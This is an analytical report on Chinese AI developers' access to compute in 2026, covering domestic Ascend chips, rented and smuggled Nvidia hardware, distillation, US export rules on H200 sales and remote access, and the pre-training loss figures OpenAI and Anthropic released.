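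Z.ai says it trained GLM-Image, an image generator with 16 billion parameters, entirely on domestic chips. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) says the model is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the company's largest models. For its language model GLM-5.3, Z.ai kept the previous base model and credited post-training with most of a 50% improvement in coding. If other developers can do the same, a shortage of chips suited to pre-training may not stop them from releasing better models, at least for a while.

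| Developer | Pre-training | RL and other post-training | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | H800 for V3 (technical report); Blackwell for V4 (evidence from weights); Ascend planned for V5 (press) | H800 for R1 (technical report); unclear for V4 | Ascend 950 for V4 (press) |
| Alibaba | Hopper for the latest Qwen examined (weights); T-Head chips for the next, stage unstated (chief executive) | Unclear | T-Head chips, at least in part (chief executive) |
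| Moonshot | Blackwell for Kimi K3 (weights) | Possibly Blackwell for K2.7-Code (weights) | Unclear |
| Z.ai | Hopper for the latest model examined (weights); domestic chips for GLM-Image (company) | Unclear | Unclear |

Soha reports that Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on its own clusters of specialised AI chips. This seems unusual, since Wu and colleagues guess from the job postings that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. ByteDance, for example, wanted an engineer to speed up inference on Nvidia chips, and for another post it preferred candidates who knew the Chinese chips Ascend or Cambricon.

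### What the domestic chips can do

Huawei makes two versions of the Ascend 950. Most of the specifications below come from *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. Those for the V900 come from IT之家.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 950PR | Zhenwu V900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rate (trillion operations per second) | 780 (16-bit) | About 1,000 (8-bit) | 1,784 (4-bit) | Three times the M890's; no absolute figure |
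| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 1.6 | Not given |
| Memory (GB) | Not given | 144 | 128 | 216 |
| Links to other chips (GB per second) | Not given | 2,000 | Not given | 1,200 |
| Main purpose | Training and inference | Training and decoding | Prefill | Training and inference |

Slow arithmetic mainly limits pre-training and RL updates, while low memory bandwidth limits rollouts and serving. The 950DT has the same bandwidth as the H20 and over three times its 8-bit arithmetic rate, though that rate is only half the H100's. With 8-bit weights, its break-even point is 125 tokens per reading of the weights, compared with 37 for the H20 and 295 for the H100. It should generate rollouts well, even in fairly large batches, and be usable for pre-training. This balance suits DeepSeek because, with inputs of a million tokens, V4-Pro's key-value cache is a tenth the size of V3.2's,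 so many more answers fit in memory at once. The H20's slow arithmetic would soon limit how fast it could generate them. The 950PR has too little bandwidth to be good at long rollouts.

Links between chips used to matter mostly for training, but very large mixture-of-experts models also need them for inference because their experts sit on different chips. According to an analysis that Latent Space cites, serving Kimi K3 to many users may take 64 or more GPUs with fast connections between them. DeepSeek calculates that each 1 GB per second of link speed can support 6.1 trillion operations per second in V4-Pro's experts. At that ratio, a 950DT needs about 160 GB per second. It has 2,000, so its links are unlikely to limit the exchange between experts. Connections between separate groups of chips are usually slower and could still limit a large pre-training run.

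Software is a weakness at every stage, because developers have to adapt programs written for CUDA to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes vLLM-Ascend, the Huawei version of a popular program for serving models, as a separate, fast-changing codebase with only some of the original's features. But support for the most important models arrives quickly. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, Huawei had documented inference for V4 on the day of its release.

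Production figures are incomplete. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* used an older projection of 1.9 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips over 2024 and 2025. T-Head has shipped 560,000 AI chips in total. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* argues that China could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced manufacturing capacity to them. Actual output depends on how much of that capacity goes to phones and other products, and on how many of the dies work. China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, raised its total capacity by about 10% in the year to September 2026, but that figure includes capacity for many simpler chips.

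### Training DeepSeek-V4 on Ascend

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, is the most detailed account of large-model training on Ascend. The institute's engineers trained V4-Pro further on Ascend 910Cs. They continued next-token prediction on texts about operations research (the mathematics of scheduling and allocating resources), then fine-tuned the model on worked problems. The model's average score on four operations research tests rose from 70.2% to 77.3%.

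With the publicly available software, utilisation was only 11.67%. The engineers found that communication between chips took up 52% of the time the chips spent running operations: 25% went on combining partial results, 19% on passing data between groups of layers, and, thanks to the fast links, less than 8% on the exchange between experts.

V4's attention mechanism was also a problem. It saves compute by having each token attend to only some of the earlier ones, but on Ascend, finding and moving the right data took so long that the arithmetic units were mostly idle, whereas ordinary matrix multiplication kept the chip's matrix unit over 90% busy. Attention accounted for about a quarter of the time not spent on communication. The engineers rearranged the work across chips and used an AI agent to rewrite slow operations, and utilisation rose to 34.22%, close to the top of the range Denain and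 Wu assume for pre-training.

At that rate, pre-training V4-Pro from scratch would take about 10 million chip-hours, or 42 days on 10,000 of the 910Cs. At the original 11.67% utilisation, it would take four months. This assumes that utilisation would stay the same on so many chips, which is doubtful. The institute's published stability test used 128 chips, and if each chip is equally likely to fail, a cluster of 10,000 would break down about 80 times as often as that. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that the Shenzhen government has described post-training V4-Pro on 1,000 chips. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, calls the project a leap but writes that Chinese chipmakers are still struggling with training.

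The institute's project did not include RL, so it doesn't show how well Ascend handles the constant switching between rollouts and updates.

According to an estimate from the Chinese press, repeated by The Standard, training a model with 2 trillion parameters takes 30,000 H100s or 60,000 910Cs. The 910C has 79% of the H100's 16-bit arithmetic rate, so this two-to-one ratio implies that its utilisation is about a third lower. The same estimate treats an Ascend 950 as equal to an H100, which looks optimistic because the 950DT has half the H100's 8-bit rate.

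### Rented chips

After the 2023 rules, many Chinese developers turned to data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. Pre-training is easy to do remotely, since the developer only has to send the text abroad and bring the weights back. According to Epoch AI data cited by Fernholz, Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia accelerators in 2024 and 2025, though not all of them served Chinese customers. The Wall Street Journal, as cited by Financial Express, reported that 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia were for ByteDance's use. That would be enough for about ten clusters of the size that may have trained V4-Pro.

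Renting chips was not illegal in itself when DePue's study came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. So the Blackwell match in a model's weights is not evidence of smuggling. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that in November 2026 Washington began requiring licences for large rentals to Chinese customers.

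### Smuggled chips

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have reached China despite the restrictions. SemiAnalysis analysts compared shipments through the supply chain with the data centres and installed chips they could find outside China. More chips had left the factories than they could account for, and they concluded that many of the missing ones are in China.

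The firm's full data are private, but Nanos and colleagues support the estimate with trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some mismatch is normal, because when a Taiwanese server reaches China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. The category also includes ordinary servers. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000–450,000 each on average, and Nanos and colleagues say only AI servers are that expensive. They value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

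If each server costs $400,000 and holds eight chips, $11 billion buys about 220,000 chips, much less than 1.5 gigawatts' worth. Nanos and colleagues think the largest source is re-exports from the United States, so most of their estimate depends on evidence that outsiders can't check.

Converting gigawatts to chips adds uncertainty. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* divides 1.5 gigawatts by the power rating of a single chip and gets 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million of the newer B200s. If the 1.5 gigawatts also cover the rest of the server and cooling, and these double the power per chip, both numbers halve. The estimate leaves out chips that Nvidia designed for China, such as the H800 and H20.

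Other estimates vary just as widely. Fernholz cites an Epoch AI estimate of about two million chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, while Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) gives Epoch AI's range as 290,000 to 1.6 million through 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* cites Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI compute, and possibly more than half.

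ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total compute in April 2026, including rented chips, at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. Counting chips and calculating how many chips Chinese models would need gave about the same number, but the estimate is presented as reliable only to within a factor of ten. If the smuggled chips were 2.1 million H200s, which do arithmetic at the same rate as H100s, they would make up three quarters of that total.

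The individual cases are much smaller. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others, alleging that $510 million worth of servers had gone to China and that Alibaba had obtained them. Taiwanese authorities accuse another group of sending 74 servers with B300 chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes loan documents that place a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. At $400,000 a server, these cases add up to roughly 11,000 chips. That is a tiny part of any national estimate, but more than DeepSeek probably used to pre-train V4-Pro. The national total matters more for how many companies can train such models, how much RL they can do and how many users they can serve.

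### Distillation

A developer short of chips can also save compute by distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. In the simplest version, the developer sends questions to a stronger model (the teacher), discards the answers that fail a check, and uses supervised fine-tuning to train its own model (the student) on the rest.

A student that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has to generate about 1,000 rollouts in RL to find one success. A teacher that succeeds half the time needs about two attempts, and the student then trains on a single good answer. The total compute can also be small. Fine-tuning V3's base model on 800,000 answers (the number DeepSeek used for R1) averaging 8,000 tokens each takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a tenth of the rough estimate for R1-Zero's RL.

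DeepSeek combined V4's specialists through on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for every token. The student gets feedback on each token, whereas RL with a pass-or-fail reward gives one result for the whole attempt. This method works best with full access to the teacher. Companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide all of these probabilities, so a Chinese developer would have to use its own models or open ones as teachers. DeepSeek still had to train its specialists with RL first.

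American companies have been trying to stop Chinese competitors from distilling their models, The Korea Times reports. TBPN Digest cites analysts who think Chinese developers narrowed the gap mainly by copying American models' outputs. That probably doesn't fully explain V4, because DeepSeek's published method describes running RL separately in each field. But distillation from American models could have given DeepSeek better starting points, and nobody outside the company can say how much that helped.

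Distillation can't replace pre-training. The few million answers a student model learns from contain only a small part of what a model learns from trillions of tokens. Distillation also depends on someone else having built a better model, so it is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead. A company that uses it still needs chips to serve its users.

In April 2026 a US House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would restrict foreign companies from distilling American frontier models. In *Eight Days in China*, matthewdwhite says he thinks the act would hurt American researchers at least as much as Chinese developers, because American companies are adopting the open Chinese models that benefit from distillation. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that the new chip restrictions and the action against distillation together amounted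 to a "total lockdown" in the short term, The Korea Times reported.

### How far behind Chinese models are

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the frontier by about three to six months on reasoning tests. At its highest reasoning effort, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on these tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro in factual knowledge. On DeepSeek's own tests of agent tasks, it did better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5. The gap in months therefore varies by task, and it also depends on how long each model is allowed to think.

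DeepSeek probably pre-trained V4 on Blackwell, so a gap of a few months is not evidence that Chinese chips are good enough for frontier training. V4-Pro's pre-training used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and DeepSeek made up for the smaller run with a more efficient design, RL and perhaps distillation. The small gap therefore doesn't mean that Chinese developers have nearly as much compute as American ones, and test scores don't measure how many people a company can serve.

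Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cites a CNBC report that limits on Nvidia chips and distillation could widen the gap through 2027. If it did widen, it would be hard to tell which limit was responsible, especially because DeepSeek and Alibaba are changing chips at the same time. DeepSeek's V5 and Alibaba's next Qwen will provide better evidence about domestic hardware if the companies disclose which chips they used for pre-training and which they used to generate rollouts.

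## January to November 2026: Export rules that count total computing power

The United States changed its chip rules twice in 2026, loosening them in January and tightening them in November. The January rule gave Chinese companies a way to buy Nvidia's H200, a chip that is good at both pre-training and RL. The November rule restricted how much computing power Chinese companies could rent abroad. Both rules limit aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. This sum is the same whether the chips are used for pre-training, RL or inference.

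### The H200 rule

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia and AMD could sell the H200 and the similar MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee for the US government, according to JD Supra (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would refuse a licence for such chips. It now decides case by case if a chip meets three conditions:

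- its TPP is below 21,000
- its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s
- it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out

AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, so it barely qualifies. The H200's TPP is 15,832, more than three times the level at which the 2023 rule presumed denial. The third condition stops Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the A800 and H20.

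Neither earlier rule had a bandwidth limit, which the Institute for Progress had suggested in 2025 as a way to control inference chips. But in this rule the limit only determines how BIS reviews a licence application. It doesn't create a licence requirement for a chip whose arithmetic is slow enough to fall below the older thresholds.

An exporter also has to show that its sales of the product to China and Macau, measured in aggregate TPP, will be no more than half of its sales to customers in the United States. The count starts from the product's first shipment to American customers. For example, if Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China. Those chips would add substantially to China's total compute, which ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. At 35% utilisation, 500,000 H200s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about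 a week.

The cap will rise slowly once American customers switch to newer chips, because only further US sales of the same product increase it. It won't shrink, though, because past sales still count.

Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips to confirm their computing speed, memory and connections. The laboratory can't have a financial interest in the deal or belong to a Chinese company. Only exports from the United States get the easier review, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the country first, which also lets the government collect its fee.

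The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of Chinese companies that will use the chips remotely. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that nobody will transfer the weights of models trained on those chips to users not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese developer that trains a model on rented, licensed H200s from publishing the weights, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do with their models.

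### A chip for both stages

The H200 does arithmetic at the same rate as the H100 but has more memory and faster access to it. The table compares the H200 with the two chips from the earlier calculations. The last row repeats the example of an 8-billion-parameter model writing answers that have reached 16,000 tokens.

| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 148 | 989 |
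| Memory (GB) | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Tokens per reading of the weights at break-even | 295 | 37 | 206 |
| Speed in arithmetic-limited work such as pre-training (H100 = 1) | 1 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Speed in generating long rollouts (H100 = 1) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.6 |

The H20 worked best in mixed clusters, where H800s updated the model. A company with H200s doesn't need a mixed cluster, because H200s can pre-train a model, generate its rollouts, update it and serve it to users. People who defended H20 sales could point out that the chip was poor at pre-training, but that defence doesn't apply to the H200.

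The official argument for the sales is commercial. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, says in the bureau's *News and Updates* (2026) that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is the dependence argument from the H20 dispute, applied to a better chip. Chinese developers have more reason to stay with Nvidia's software if they can buy an H200 rather than only an H20, so H200 sales might do more to keep them dependent, but would also add much more to China's compute in the meantime.

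One objection to the H20 sales was that every chip made for China took up manufacturing capacity that could have supplied Americans. To address this, the January rule requires the exporter to certify that no American order will be late and that foundries won't divert capacity from similar or more advanced chips for US users. If the rule is read strictly, no exporter could certify this while foundries are full, because any advanced wafer made for China could have been made for an American customer. How strict the safeguard is therefore depends on the evidence BIS demands. BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year.

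### Why total compute may matter more than the stage

A developer's final training runs, pre-training and RL together, use only a small part of the computing power that goes into a new model. In an Epoch AI analysis, Denain and Wu found that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. They also took less than half of the research compute at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest goes on experiments, failed attempts, unreleased models and data generation.

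Denain and Wu calculated these shares by estimating the FLOP in each final run and converting them to GPU-hours with an assumed utilisation. They then multiplied the GPU-hours by a rental price and compared that cost with the company's spending on research compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year, so a tenth is roughly $500 million.

Under the assumed ranges of 15–35% for pre-training utilisation and $1.50–3.00 an hour for prices, the cost of a given run could vary by a factor of 4.7. If the estimate of a tenth is in the middle of that range, the true share could be from 5% to 22%. The FLOP counts are also uncertain, because OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models or their training data, and Epoch AI's range for one closed model spans a factor of ten. Final runs would exceed half of OpenAI's research compute only if both errors were large and in the same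 direction. The line between an experiment and a final run is also partly a matter of definition, particularly when a developer applies RL to the same base model several times.

If final training runs use about 10% of a company's research compute, the dispute over pre-training and post-training concerns how that small part is divided. Doubling RL's share of the final runs from 25% to 50% would change the use of 2.5% of research compute. A chip shortage would mostly reduce the number of ideas the company can test, as Lin and Heim predicted in early 2025, and this would affect both stages.

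Followers may, however, need fewer experiments than OpenAI for the same improvement, because they can use published results. DeepSeek published its RL algorithm, for example, and anyone can now use it without repeating the work that led to it. But the results for MiniMax and Z.ai are evidence that followers can't skip nearly all the experiments, since both companies follow the frontier and still spend most of their research compute on something other than final runs.

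The type of chip still matters under this argument. RL experiments need rollouts, just as final runs do, so a laboratory that tests mostly RL methods still benefits from memory bandwidth.

### The remote-access rule

For several years, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy. A 2023 rule banned exporting chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it was unclear whether renting counted (National Law Review, 2026). BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules.

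The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS decides on applications case by case.

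Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very probable. A supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't give enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows about a violation until the supplier resolves the doubt.

The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original import. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

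The threshold counts access to computing power, whatever the customer uses it for. BIS writes that it wants to limit power that companies can use for "training or running" advanced models, and none of the law firm summaries of the rule mentions an exemption for inference. An exemption would have been hard to enforce, because a company could have described most of an RL run as inference.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show users. The data centre may provide computing power above the threshold for a system that only makes recommendations, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify, and Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026)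 says the exception also excludes recommenders that incorporate generative models.

This exception could matter a great deal for a company like ByteDance, which runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains language models. ByteDance reportedly had access to 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. If they are B200s, their combined computing power is about 108 times the threshold. The same chips can switch from ranking videos to generating rollouts within a day, so BIS would have to check continually how they were being used.

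According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also applies when an intermediary uses remote access to train or supply models for a covered company. The National Law Review article points out that the rule's text doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in data centres inside the United States, because those chips have never left the country.

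The rule also restricts access to chips in other ways. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Foreign foundries have fewer ways to show that a chip designed by a Chinese company is exempt.

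BIS may not have the power to do all this. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over cloud access, but Congress hadn't passed it. WilmerHale thinks this leaves the legal basis of parts of the rule unclear. BIS also says that the 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it urges companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such statements about past arrangements significant but contestable. A company that rents out a lot of computing power in Malaysia has good reason to challenge them.

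### What 12 million TPP can do

The table shows how many chips exceed the threshold. The TPP figures and chip counts come from the National Law Review article, and the last column is the number of chips multiplied by the memory bandwidth of each.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Combined memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 2,500 |
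| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 3,600 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 3,400 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 2,700 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 1,800 |

A company generating rollouts gets twice as much bandwidth under the threshold from H200s as from B300s. The B300's TPP is high because exporters must calculate it with whichever number format gives the highest result, and the chip is very fast in 4-bit arithmetic. Its 16-bit rate is about the same as the B200's. For work that can't use 4-bit numbers, older chips therefore make better use of the allowance.

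The H20 may not count toward the total, because the control covers chips on the lists that BIS drew up in 2023 and the H20 is just below their thresholds. BIS can still require a licence for particular items by notifying a company.

DeepSeek's published GPU-hours give an idea of what a company could do with 758 H100s:

- R1-Zero's RL: 101,000 GPU-hours / 758 = 133 hours, or 5.6 days
- V3's pre-training: 2.664 million GPU-hours / 758 = 3,515 hours, or 146 days

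The same 758 H100s could repeat R1-Zero's RL in under six days but would need nearly five months to pre-train its base model. The calculation assumes that an H100 does as much in an hour as the H800s DeepSeek used, which probably makes these times slightly too long, because the H100 has faster links. It also assumes that DeepSeek's software would run as efficiently on 758 chips as on 512 or 2,048, that the chips do nothing else and that every run succeeds the first time.

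A customer can keep 757 H100s indefinitely without crossing the threshold, because TPP measures a rate. In a year, the chips provide 6.6 million GPU-hours. The next table shows how long larger jobs would take on them.

| Job | Million GPU-hours | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training, at 35% utilisation | 7.8 | 14 months |
| 10²⁶ operations, at 35% utilisation | 80 | 12 years |
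| Grok 4's RL, if it took half of a $500 million budget at $2 an hour | 125 | 19 years |

The threshold therefore allows RL on the scale of early 2025, including R1-Zero's run, which was small enough to fit easily. It also allows a company willing to wait to pre-train a model like V3. It rules out completing frontier pre-training or RL runs in a useful time. An RL run as large as Grok 4's is even less feasible than a pre-training run of 10²⁶ operations.

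It is less clear whether several Chinese customers share one allowance. WilmerHale says BIS counts the access of all covered companies at a data centre, while a second National Law Review (2026) article refers to access for "a company". If customers share the allowance, a data centre with ten of them could give each only about 75 H100s. If each customer has its own, the data centre could serve any number of them.

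### Reinforcement learning across distant sites

A Chinese developer could try to rent 757 H100s from each of several data centres. To prevent this, BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Under the rule, digital links count as well as physical ones. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping computing power for Chinese customers separate.

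Large operators increasingly connect their sites in this way. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data* reports that Google plans to treat a whole campus of buildings as one system, and that Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to join data centres in different regions. These systems would clearly be linked, but RL can also run across machines that are much less closely connected.

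INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters that the American company Prime Intellect released in May 2025, is a public example. The company started from an open reasoning model and improved it with RL, using rollouts from volunteers' GPUs in many parts of the world. The process had four parts:

1. A volunteer's machine downloaded the current weights from a relay server.
2. It wrote attempts at mathematics and programming problems and sent them back.
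3. Other machines checked the attempts, including whether the volunteer had really used the right model.
4. A central cluster updated the model, and the relay servers began sending out the new weights.

All parts of the system ran at the same time, so the volunteers' computers kept generating attempts with the old weights while the new ones were being sent. Prime Intellect reported that, in its tests, training worked about as well when the attempts came from a model up to four updates old. The weights take up 64 GB in 16-bit numbers. Sending them out took about 14 minutes, or roughly 600 megabits a second, which a good office internet connection can handle.

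INTELLECT-2 improved only slightly on the model it started from, which had already been trained with a lot of RL. It is evidence that the arrangement works, but we can infer little from it about how much a larger run would gain.

A rough calculation for DeepSeek's models shows why distance matters so much less for rollouts than for pre-training. In V3's pre-training, a step covered up to 63 million tokens and took about 20 seconds. If two sites connected at 25 gigabits a second shared that job in the ordinary way, they would have to exchange updates for all 671 billion parameters at every step. In 16-bit numbers, those updates total 1.34 terabytes and would take seven minutes to send, leaving the chips idle more than 95% of the time.

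Each step of R1-Zero's RL took about 69 seconds. Sending out a complete set of 8-bit weights would take three and a half minutes, or about three steps, which is within the delay that Prime Intellect found harmless. The text sent back is far smaller, at about 16 megabytes if the 512 attempts in a step average 8,000 tokens. Zhong and colleagues had also found that they could move rollouts to another data centre and still get more work done for the money.

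Researchers can also pre-train a model across distant sites, mainly by letting each site train alone for many steps before combining the results. Prime Intellect used this method for an earlier model with 10 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, and a developer would have to show that the method still works as well at that scale.

In an RL run of this kind, the data centres don't need to be connected. A developer in China could rent chips from several unrelated operators, send each the latest weights and collect the attempts on its own servers. The operators wouldn't balance workloads or replicate one another's data, and each might see only a customer below the threshold. BIS could argue that the customer's software links them digitally, but a supplier would then have to know what an operator's customer rents elsewhere. So the 12 million limit is likely to be much harder to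 enforce for rollouts than for pre-training.

The developer could also run the updates on chips it already owns. Generation took 71% of the GPU-hours in Olmo 3's RL. At that ratio, 757 rented H100s generating rollouts would support about 310 similar chips doing updates in China, for a total of nearly 1,070 chips.

Splitting a training run across data centres becomes impractical as the run grows. Grok 4's RL took an estimated 125 million GPU-hours. Completing that in six months would require about 28,500 H100s, or 38 separate data centres with 757 each. Somebody would probably notice a company renting the largest permitted amount from 38 operators, but a run a tenth the size would need only four.

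### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. According to the second National Law Review article, the repeal removed the country tiers, several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. That control included the 10²⁶ threshold, so BIS no longer has a rule that defines a dangerous model by the number of operations used to train it.

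The earlier rule would have let a buyer in most countries import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. The two limits work differently, though lawyers have compared them to show how low the new one is. The old limit was meant for buyers outside China and applied to each year's purchases, so a company that used all of it for five years would have owned about 8,500 H100s. The new limit applies to the computing power that Chinese companies can use at any one time, and doesn't accumulate.

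Measuring capacity avoids some of the problems with the 10²⁶ threshold, because BIS doesn't have to decide whether rollouts count as training data or estimate how much RL a developer added to an open model. But it also removes control over finished models. A company that trains a model legally, in an American data centre or on an allied country's chips, no longer needs a licence under this provision to send the weights abroad, however much compute it used.

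### Two paths for the compute gap

The effect of the new limits depends heavily on whether the government enforces them. On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies. Megaspeed is a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, says officials had stalled the listing for months.

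The research firm's analysts, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, compare two policies. They measure the compute gap by dividing the total computing power installed in the United States by the total available to Chinese companies, including capacity they rent.

Under the first policy, Trump makes a deal with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers. Under the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The results for 2030 also depend on how quickly China increases its own chip production.

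| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow Chinese production | Gap in 2030, fast Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Both scenarios assume that the United States closes off smuggling and unregulated renting. If those routes stayed open under a deal, Chinese companies would have little reason to go through American providers, where the U.S. government can see what they use. The assumption is demanding, given estimates of how many chips smugglers have already brought into China. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy between the two scenarios is most likely, because the White House worries about Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

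People who favour sales, such as Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that strict controls would speed up Chinese production. If they are right, the choice is between strict enforcement with fast production and a deal with slow production. The gap in 2030 is five times in both cases, so the controls would have gained nothing by that date. If Chinese production doesn't depend on US policy, strict enforcement leaves a larger gap than a deal, whether production is slow (17 times instead of 5) or fast (5 times instead of 3).

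The choice also depends on which years matter most. Anthropic and others who want tighter controls think AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help, and that whoever develops such AI first could gain a decisive lead. For them, the 2027 figures matter most, and strict enforcement does better even if it later encourages Chinese production. Huang and his allies expect AI to keep developing gradually, so they give more weight to 2030 and later.

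A ratio of total compute doesn't show how either country would use its share. The American total includes chips that serve users and run ordinary business software, and China could concentrate its smaller stock in a few laboratories. Even with a 17-fold gap, one Chinese company might have enough chips for a frontier training run, though it would have fewer left for experiments and for users.

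## November and December 2026: What the laboratories' loss curves show

Comparisons of total computing power leave out how much each laboratory gets from its chips. For pre-training, the loss of the finished base model is a more direct measure, but frontier developers rarely published it. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's figures from GPT-3.5 onward. He wanted developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that none would cross until they could monitor their models better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author on the 2020 scaling laws paper, replied with Anthropic's figures on 4 December. With both curves, outsiders can start to judge how much recent progress came from pre-training, and how much of that came from extra compute.

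### Predicting the company's own code

OpenAI reports its pre-training loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that this is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, the negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the log-perplexity is 1.03. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score 0.

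The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose code because OpenAI now judges its pre-training mostly by the loss on this code. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes their predictions of code a poor guide to their general ability.

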